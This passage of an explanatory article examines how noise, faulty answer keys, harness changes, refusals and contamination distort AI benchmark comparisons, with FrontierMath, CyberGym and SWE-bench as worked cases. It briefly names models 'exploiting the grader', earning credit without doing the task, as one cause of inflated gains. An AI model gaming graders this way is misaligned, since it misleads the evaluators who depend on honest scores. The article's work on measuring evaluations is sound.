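The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of drawing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. Qiu calculated that those 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones. The effect of clustering therefore depends on how alike the related tasks are, which evaluators can estimate from earlier models' results.

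### Repeated answers and the size of the test

Evaluators can reduce the noise from a model's varying answers by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then removes a third of the variance, and asking six times removes five ninths. Further repeats cannot remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

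Averaging repeated runs helps more in a paired comparison, where much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out. Wang calculates that for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing alone reduces the 95% margin from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs:

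$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain to detect, $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores, $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a model's answers to the same question, and $K$ is the number of answers per question. The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$.

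In an example that leaves out answer noise, Miller sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9 and calculates that detecting a 3-point gain takes about 969 questions. But he assumes a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5, so $\omega^2$ should be 1/12 and the answer about 727 questions. His advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions still holds, because real models have answer noise. With one answer per question and the level of noise in his other examples, detecting the same gain would take about 3,600 questions.

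For two models near 80%, with one attempt per task and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the following sizes.

| Gain to detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 126 |
| 5 points | 502 |
| 3 points | 1,395 |
| 2 points | 3,140 |
| 1 point | 12,558 |

This gives the ten-point convention some practical justification. A test with a few hundred tasks can reliably detect a ten-point gain but will usually miss a two-point one.

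### Small tests

The 1.96 rule depends on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few tasks, the approximation can be poor. If a model solves 38 of 40 tasks, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 88.2% to 101.8%. If it solves all 40, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if there were no uncertainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results, where the true success rate is known. They generated 20,000 sets of results at each of four test sizes, from three questions to 100, with true rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, also missed the true rate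 too often.

For a single model, they recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and can't extend beyond 0% or 100%. If $\hat p$ is the measured score and $z=1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\pm\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

For 38 out of 40, it runs from 83.5% to 98.6%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian calculation, which treats every true success rate as equally likely before the test and then works out which rates fit the results. It can also compare two models. If one solves 30 of 40 tasks and the other solves 34, there is about an 86% chance that the second is better, assuming independent results. So even a ten-point gain on 40 tasks leaves about a one-in-seven chance that the new model is no better. They also give versions for paired and clustered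 results, where the standard corrections failed on small tests too.

They disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept that his formulas work for tests with thousands of questions, and they decline to name a size at which the formulas become safe. At 100 questions, coverage falls short by a modest 2.5 percentage points on average. The shortfall matters more for models that score near 0% or 100%, and frontier models often score near the top.

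### Variation between runs of an agent

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, so a small early difference can lead to a very different result. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on real business software, includes an expense claim on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. These differences only partly average out over a whole benchmark.

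Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 attempts in total. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next token. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations. The standard deviation between runs was usually about 1.5 points.

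Scores varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to zero. In theory, this setting should make a model's output identical every time, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences. In one pair of runs at this setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its plan slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

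Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, one run of each agent is enough to detect a 10-point improvement, while a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs. Nine runs could show that an agent is better at those 500 tasks, but showing that it is better at similar tasks too would require a larger difference.

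Hardware can also affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared six settings for limits on memory and processing power, using the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than when the recommended limits were strictly enforced.

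The strict limits stopped programs that briefly used too much memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level prevented most of these errors but hardly changed the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points because agents could use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

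Repeating the test on the same machine doesn't average out this kind of error, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on such tests unless the configurations are known to match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to set the limits for version 4.0. They chose limits generous enough not to affect the scores and gave agents eight hours for every task.

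### Selecting the best result

The margins given so far assume that someone chose the comparison before seeing the results. Launch announcements tend to feature the largest gains, which are also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the old one, and its developer tests both on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of 4 points on the difference. The largest apparent gain will average about 7.5 points. The chance that at least one gain reaches 10 points is 12%, compared with 0.6% for a single benchmark chosen in advance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 benchmarks, this raises the required margin from 7.8 points to about 12.

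The same effect inflates the scores at the top of a leaderboard, where the leader is likely to be both good and lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models on it and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess down to estimate the inflation at the benchmark's full size. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they used half of each benchmark's tasks to pick the leader and the other half to score it again. Correcting for the estimated inflation reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

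On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck contributed 0.9 points of that score. They could not reliably separate the top 13 entries. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because the previous record had also benefited from selection and some of the inflation cancels out. But the typical increase on this benchmark is too small to establish that the new leader is better.

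Selection can also occur within a single row of a launch table. OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0 are the highest scores at any effort setting. If five settings were equally good and their scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest would average 1.7 points above the true level. Using the older model's highest score as well would remove much of this bias from the comparison.

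### What a significant difference leaves open

A statistically significant gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it may come from a change of harness or from training on the test's tasks. Running more tasks under the same conditions only makes such a gain look more certain.

A statistically significant gain can also be trivial. Wang imagines two models, one that answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough repeated answers, the one-point difference becomes significant, although both models would score 100% if graded on their majority answer to each question. A real gain can also fail to reach significance. On the 198-question test without pairing, a model with a true gain of 8 points would show a gain below the 7.9-point margin about half the time.

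The usual significance test also compares the gain with zero, whereas a step change has to exceed the gain that the trend predicted. In the worked example, an 11-point gain had a 52% chance of being a step. If the spreads in that example describe true gains, they leave out measurement noise. Adding the noise would lower the probability to 13% on a 198-question test without pairing, even though an 11-point gain is statistically significant on that test, and to 32% on a 500-task test with paired results.

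## Can a score jump when the model has not changed?

A model's score can double because someone has corrected the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, and replaced it with a corrected version. On Tier 4, the hardest set, the same GPT-5.5 model reportedly scored 35% on the old version and 73% on the new one. Anyone who saw only the two scores could have mistaken the 38-point increase for a step change.

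### What the FrontierMath audit changed

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose during the human review that followed. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
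|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 |
| Private problems, before and after | 290 and 285 | 48 and 41 |

Published scores come from the private problems. The 35.4% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, and 73% corresponds to 30 of the 41 in the new one.

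Removing problems can explain only a small part of the rise. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems, removing them would have raised its score by six points, to 17 out of 41, or 41%. Correcting problems can explain much more. If GPT-5.5 had also failed all 12 corrected problems before the corrections and solved them all afterwards, its score would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%.

That is still one problem short of 30, even under the most favourable assumptions. GPT-5.5 must therefore have solved at least one problem, and probably several, that it had failed before and that Epoch had not altered. Ordinary variation between runs or a different reasoning effort could explain this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the same test conditions as the page for the new version, including the prompt, the Python tools and the limit of one million tokens.

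Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the new version, describes the errors as small but critical. It reports higher scores across the board and similar rankings. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The audit therefore raised FrontierMath's estimate of AI mathematical ability far more than it changed how the models ranked.

Scores from the two versions still appear side by side. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* ranks GPT-5.5 Pro's April result, from before the audit, one place below the 46.3% that Qwen 3.8 Max scored on the corrected problems in August. The entries are labelled by version, but the order makes Qwen look slightly better than GPT-5.5 Pro. But the standard GPT-5.5, which is weaker than Pro, reportedly scored 73% on the problems Qwen attempted.

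Smaller corrections had already changed scores on the first version. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem and one in the statement of another. GPT-5.2 Pro received credit for both problems, which added 4.2 points to its score on the 48-problem test. GPT-5.2 also solved both at its "high" effort setting, but solved only the first at the more expensive "xhigh" setting.

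### How faulty questions lower the maximum score

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a test's questions have wrong answer keys or faulty graders. If a model passes a fraction $p$ of the sound questions and earns credit on a fraction $q$ of the faulty ones, its score is

$$S=(1-f)\,p+f\,q.$$

On FrontierMath, $q$ should be small because most answers are exact numbers or expressions, and a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key by luck. One public problem was misstated, and several models repeatedly answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as written but did not match the key.

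If $q$ is zero, the highest possible score is $1-f$, and every true gain shrinks by the same factor. With 42% of questions faulty, a model that improved by ten points on the sound questions would gain only 5.8 points on the test. The missing progress appears all at once when someone repairs the questions.

The errors in Tiers 1–3 affected 128 of 300 problems. If no model could earn a point on those problems, the maximum score was about 57%, and GPT-5.5's original 51.7% was close to it. The true maximum was probably a little higher, since a correct answer to a flawed problem could sometimes still be marked correct. Even so, it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the 51.7% score that half of the benchmark was still beyond the model.

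Wrong answer keys are rarer on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but researchers still find them. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for questions where all 12 chose the same answer but the key gave another.

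They found 69. The key was wrong in all 63 cases they could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of those. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

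Agreement among models is a precise way to find wrong keys, but it misses many. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. Yue and Vance found 29 more errors, which brings the total to 114, or 2.1% of the questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole test, but that figure also includes unclear questions and answer options that were garbled during extraction from their source.

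Such errors can change a ranking only if they affect some models' scores more than others. The 61 questions that all 12 models answered correctly against the key lowered every model's score by the same 1.1 points. On the other 51 questions with wrong keys, the models did not all disagree with the key, so some may have gained credit for a wrong answer while others lost it for a right one. In the worst case, this could shift the gap between two models by 0.9 points, which matters only when they are nearly tied.

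Answer keys also appear to be faulty for a smaller set of hard medical questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models all missed 107 questions across several benchmarks, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative to the key. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as an auditor, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. The four leading models disagreed on 445 questions, which decide close comparisons, and Claude made the same judgement about 60 of them. No clinicians checked these verdicts independently, and models trained on similar web data can make the same mistake.

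Correcting a benchmark can reorder models whose scores are close. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Among the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the revision.

Faulty graders can also raise scores. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes a public test set whose checks let some incorrect solutions pass. Repairing such a grader lowers scores. An audit that starts from the answers marked wrong will miss these cases, so it will raise scores even if the grader wrongly passed answers as often as it wrongly failed them.

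### Harness, tools and prompts

Even with perfect questions, the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI study of SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Clauday's *WildClawBench Says Claude Opus 4.7 Tops Out at 62.2%* reports that a different harness shifted one model's score by up to 18 points on WildClawBench, where each task takes about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls. All three figures are maximums, so a typical change of harness will matter less.

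Harnesses matter so much for agents because they determine what the model can see and do. One harness might let the model search a whole folder with a single command, while another makes it open files one at a time. A harness may also cut off long outputs or stop a run after a fixed number of steps.

Using one harness for every model can also be unfair. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests agents under common conditions, and its team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the leaderboard's standard harness on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. It did far better, especially after a few grading errors were corrected, and within three days the team had checked his results and declared the benchmark solved.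 A reader of the leaderboard would have seen a leap in ability within two weeks of the first result, even though the model had not changed.

Prompts and sampling settings have smaller effects on question-and-answer tests. Epoch's researchers compared four popular benchmarking libraries and found that each used different prompts and temperatures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but a launch table that compared scores from two libraries could show a six-point gain for an unchanged model.

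A score can also depend on the company that serves the model. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the old Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts disrupted its attempts at 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch sent those attempts straight to the grader, which generally marked them wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%. It probably would not have solved many of the eight, but they were worth up to 17 percentage points.

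### Reasoning effort, budgets and attempts

Many models can use more or less computing power on an answer. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 also lists Pro versions, which use more computing power per answer, so readers can compare the effect of extra computing power with the effect of a new model. These are the scores on the old FrontierMath Tier 4.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain from the new model |
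|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.1% | 35.4% | 8.3 points |
| Pro | 38.0% | 39.6% | 1.6 points |

On a test with 48 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro beat the standard version of its successor, GPT-5.5. Comparing GPT-5.5 Pro with the standard GPT-5.4 would have shown a gain of 12.5 points, enough to look like a step change by the ten-point rule. These differences are well within the margin of error for so few problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro also beat the standard GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. It scored 6.6 points above the standard GPT-5.4 there, while the standard GPT-5.5 scored only 1.7 points above it.

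A larger token budget can raise a model's score by letting it do more work. In November 2025, Epoch increased the token budget on FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It then re-ran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Older models that it did not re-run kept their scores from the smaller budget, so a trend line through all the results would mix the two budgets. The increase probably has little effect on weak models that rarely reached the old limit, but it could have a large effect on a model that reasons at length and had often been cut off just before submitting an answer.

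Equal token limits don't guarantee equal amounts of work. Anthropic warns customers on its *Claude Opus 4.7* launch page that the model's new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, affects how many tokens the model uses. The same limit may therefore allow more text for one model than for another. Limits on money or hours have similar problems because prices and server speeds differ.

Extra attempts can also raise a score as much as a new model does, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol's best-of-four score on SRE-Bench. A best-of-four score may be more useful than a single-attempt score to a user who can easily check each answer.

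When two test runs differ in several ways, it may be impossible to tell which difference caused the gap in scores. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch measured about 10% the following April. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model, and the set of problems had since grown from 180 to 290. Epoch added that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness or more computing power. Nobody outside the two organisations could calculate how much each of these four possible causes contributed, because only two scores were available.

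### Refusals

A score can also depend on how evaluators handle refusals from safety filters. Claude Fable 5 had a filter that screened prompts for cybersecurity, biology and similar topics. When it flagged a question, evaluators using the model through Anthropic's developer interface received a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

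*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, shows how much this choice can matter. Vals AI, an independent testing company, calculated Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond both ways. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The two methods differed by only 0.22 points on Vals AI's overall index, because few of those tasks triggered the filter.

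Neither score measures what Fable 5 could do on its own, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts refusals as failures. The lower score may still be realistic for a customer who has chemistry questions and no access to the fallback. A researcher who wants to know whether capabilities have jumped would need scores from the unfiltered model, which the public could not use.

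### The CyberGym revision

CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known weakness in real open-source software from a general description of it. *CyberGym* includes results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, in which, with one attempt per task, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.6's 67%.

Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new comparison. *Two Red Bars*, a security blog's commentary on the launch chart, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 0.7 points below Opus 4.6 on CyberGym. OpenAI lists Opus 4.7 at 73.1%, so Opus 4.6's new score must have been about 73.8%. Mythos Preview's score was still 83.1%, so its lead over Opus 4.6 had shrunk from 16 points to about 9.

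Chance is unlikely to explain the seven points Opus 4.6 gained. With 1,507 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two runs at this score level is about 3.3 points, and it is smaller when the same model attempts the same tasks. The model was already public and had not been replaced. The most likely cause is a change in Anthropic's harness or its settings that let the model use more of its ability.

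The revision has an even greater effect on how Opus 4.7 looks. Let $A$ be the old test conditions and $B$ the new ones. The apparent gain from an old model under $A$ to a new model under $B$ has two parts:

$$S_{\text{new}}^{B}-S_{\text{old}}^{A}=\left(S_{\text{new}}^{B}-S_{\text{old}}^{B}\right)+\left(S_{\text{old}}^{B}-S_{\text{old}}^{A}\right)$$

The first bracket compares the models, and the second measures the change in conditions. The change in conditions added nearly seven points, while Opus 4.7 scored 0.7 points lower than Opus 4.6 in the comparison between models. Opus 4.7 therefore appears to have gained about six points over the original 67% for Opus 4.6, even though it made no progress on this test.

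The correct gap depends on which settings produced Mythos Preview's 83%. If Anthropic had already tested it with the improved settings, the original 16 points overstated its lead and 9 is about right. If its score came from the older settings, the 9-point gap is an uneven comparison, and Mythos Preview might also have scored higher in a new run. The original 16 points would then compare the two models under the same conditions, although a harness that lowered one model's score more than the other's could still have distorted the gap.

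### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

Most readers of a launch table can't audit the benchmarks in it. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) presents in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch rates each benchmark it reviews "Verified" or "Flawed", or concludes that there is not enough information to decide.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported eight new results two weeks later. One benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed and four had too little information available for a verdict. The sample is too small, and may be too unusual, to estimate how many benchmarks are flawed. The four undecided cases show that outside auditors may be unable to assess a benchmark if its creators don't make enough information available.

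A single label also leaves out much of what a reader needs to interpret a gain. Errors that lower every model's score equally don't affect comparisons within one version of a benchmark, but a few errors on the questions that separate the leading models may reverse their order. Even if the questions are sound, a comparison can be misleading when the two scores come from different harnesses. Epoch also builds benchmarks itself, so it has an interest in how reviewers judge them. It is some reassurance that Epoch audited its own test, FrontierMath, and published an error rate of 42%.

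### Conditions for a like-for-like comparison

Two scores support a claim about the models only if the evaluator has matched the following conditions or measured their effect.

- The tasks, answer keys and grader are from the same version, and both scores cover the same subset of tasks.
- Both models have the same tools and harness, or each has the harness that suits it best and the evaluator made a similar effort to find it.
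- Reasoning effort and the limits on tokens, time and money are the same. If the limits can't be equal in every unit, the evaluator states which one they fixed.
- Each task gets the same number of attempts, and the evaluator summarises them in the same way.
- Refusals, crashes and timeouts count the same way for both models, and the evaluator reports how many there were.

Independent evaluators can meet most of these conditions by running every model themselves. Epoch AI uses a common software framework, leaves the system prompt empty and publishes its task definitions. It keeps each model's default temperature, so sampling settings can still differ between models. On a newer benchmark of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A cheaper model can do more work for the same $300. This is fair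 to a buyer with a fixed sum to spend, but comparing ability at equal effort would need a different limit.

The most informative design tests both models under the old and new conditions. If the new model leads by ten points in each harness, the harness is unlikely to explain the lead. If it leads by ten in one and two in the other, the size of the gain depends on the harness, and no single number describes it. Four sets of runs can be expensive, especially when agents work for hours on each task. An evaluator who already has the old model's score under the old conditions and the new model's score under the new ones can learn the most from one more run by testing the old model under the new conditions.

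## Did the model improve at the skill or only at the test?

A model's score can rise more than its skill even when the test conditions stay the same. In a 2026 experiment, researchers raised a small model's score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, from 66% to about 86% by training it on reworked versions of half the test's questions. The test's questions, grader and harness didn't change. A rise that doesn't carry over to other tests of the same skill is a benchmark-specific gain, which can have four causes.

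- Test items in the training data. The model has seen the questions, perhaps with their answers, and can recall them.
- Near-equivalents in the training data. The model has seen problems that look different but have the same solution.
- Targeted training. The developer has trained the model on the type of question or the answer format that the test uses.
- Exploiting the grader. The model earns credit without doing the task, for example by finding a copy of the answer or by passing checks that are too weak.

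The first two causes are both kinds of contamination. Selective reporting can also make a narrow gain look broad, if a developer publishes mainly the results of tests on which its model improved.

### Near-equivalents in the training data

Developers usually search their training data for long runs of text that match a test question, and delete what they find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates that this method misses. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test question, however different the wording.

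The researchers searched a random 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all of the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used one AI model to convert every passage and every test question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they took passages from the 0.1% closest in meaning and used a second model to judge whether each was a duplicate.

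Researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. In a hand-checked sample, the judging model wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. With 100 candidates per question, that error rate could produce several false matches, so the researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of its candidates were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain.

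The standard filters caught very few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworked versions of one half, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the change in score, in points.

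| Benchmark and training material | Half used for training | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, three kinds of reworked question | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, four kinds of reworked question | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
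| MBPP, reworked questions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The model improved as much on held-out MuSR questions as on those it had trained on, so it had learned something more general than the answers. Training on passages that were only similar in topic hardly changed its score. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the model improved on the rest of the benchmark but not on a related one.

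The evidence that the gain didn't carry over to related tests is weak. The related test for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, while random guessing would score about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance may fail to improve for many reasons. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a well-matched partner, the programming test HumanEval, and the gain did carry over to it. Reworked questions raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have become somewhat better at programming.

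The researchers also tested a more realistic share of duplicates, based on their estimate from the MBPP search that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, including four reworked versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on held-out questions than models trained on clean data. Olmo's difference was 11.4 points, partly because the clean version's score fell during training.

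A ten-point gain could therefore come entirely from contamination that ordinary filters miss. But MuSR had no duplicates in the Olmo data, so the experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were imitated as widely as a set of beginners' programming exercises. The result is a reason for caution about benchmarks with common types of question, but it doesn't measure how much of any commercial model's gain comes from such contamination.

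### Targeted training

Developers can also train a model on the type of task a test uses without using any of the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) says that this distorts comparisons between models, though it is not malpractice. A model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice exam than an equally knowledgeable one that hasn't.

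Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the idea on MMLU, the exam of academic subjects. Newer models appeared to be more accurate than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers adjusted for differences in preparation, the advantage disappeared, and old and new models followed the same curve. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so some of the sudden jumps in the debate over emergent abilities may have come from unequal preparation.

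To make the adjustment, an evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) describes the result as a measure of a model's potential. A customer who will use the model without further training may care more about the unadjusted score.

Targeted training can be worthwhile when the test resembles real work. Training a model on expense claims may make it better at filing them, and a buyer has no reason to object. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar point, that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training. Readers go wrong when they take the gain as evidence about tasks that the training did not cover. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that the field knows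 much better how to raise scores than how to build meaningful benchmarks.

### SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty tests can combine. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gave models real problem reports from open-source Python projects, along with the code from before each problem was fixed. Hidden tests checked whether the model's fix worked without breaking anything else. Many of the tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified.

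Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched models, but progress slowed as scores rose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

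They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details missing from the problem report, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the report did not include. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The figure of 59.4% corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the record.

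Some models evidently used information that was not in the problem reports. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem report did not explicitly request. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. It may have solved some of the 31 tasks by guessing correctly, but together they are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months.

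OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to find prompts that drew out memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the wording of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. This is strong evidence that some of the benchmark was in all three models' training data. It doesn't show how many tasks they had memorized or how many points this added to their scores.

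On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It said gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. The audit clearly supports this for gains of a few points near 80%. It is weaker evidence against the larger gains of earlier years, because 82 faulty tasks can't account for a rise of 30 or 40 points, and nobody has measured how much memorization helped on the sound tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch still runs 484 of the benchmark's tasks.

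### Exploiting the grader on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the tasks (27%) broken, while a separate review by engineers judged 249 (34%) broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that a smaller share, 15% to 24%, are unsolvable.

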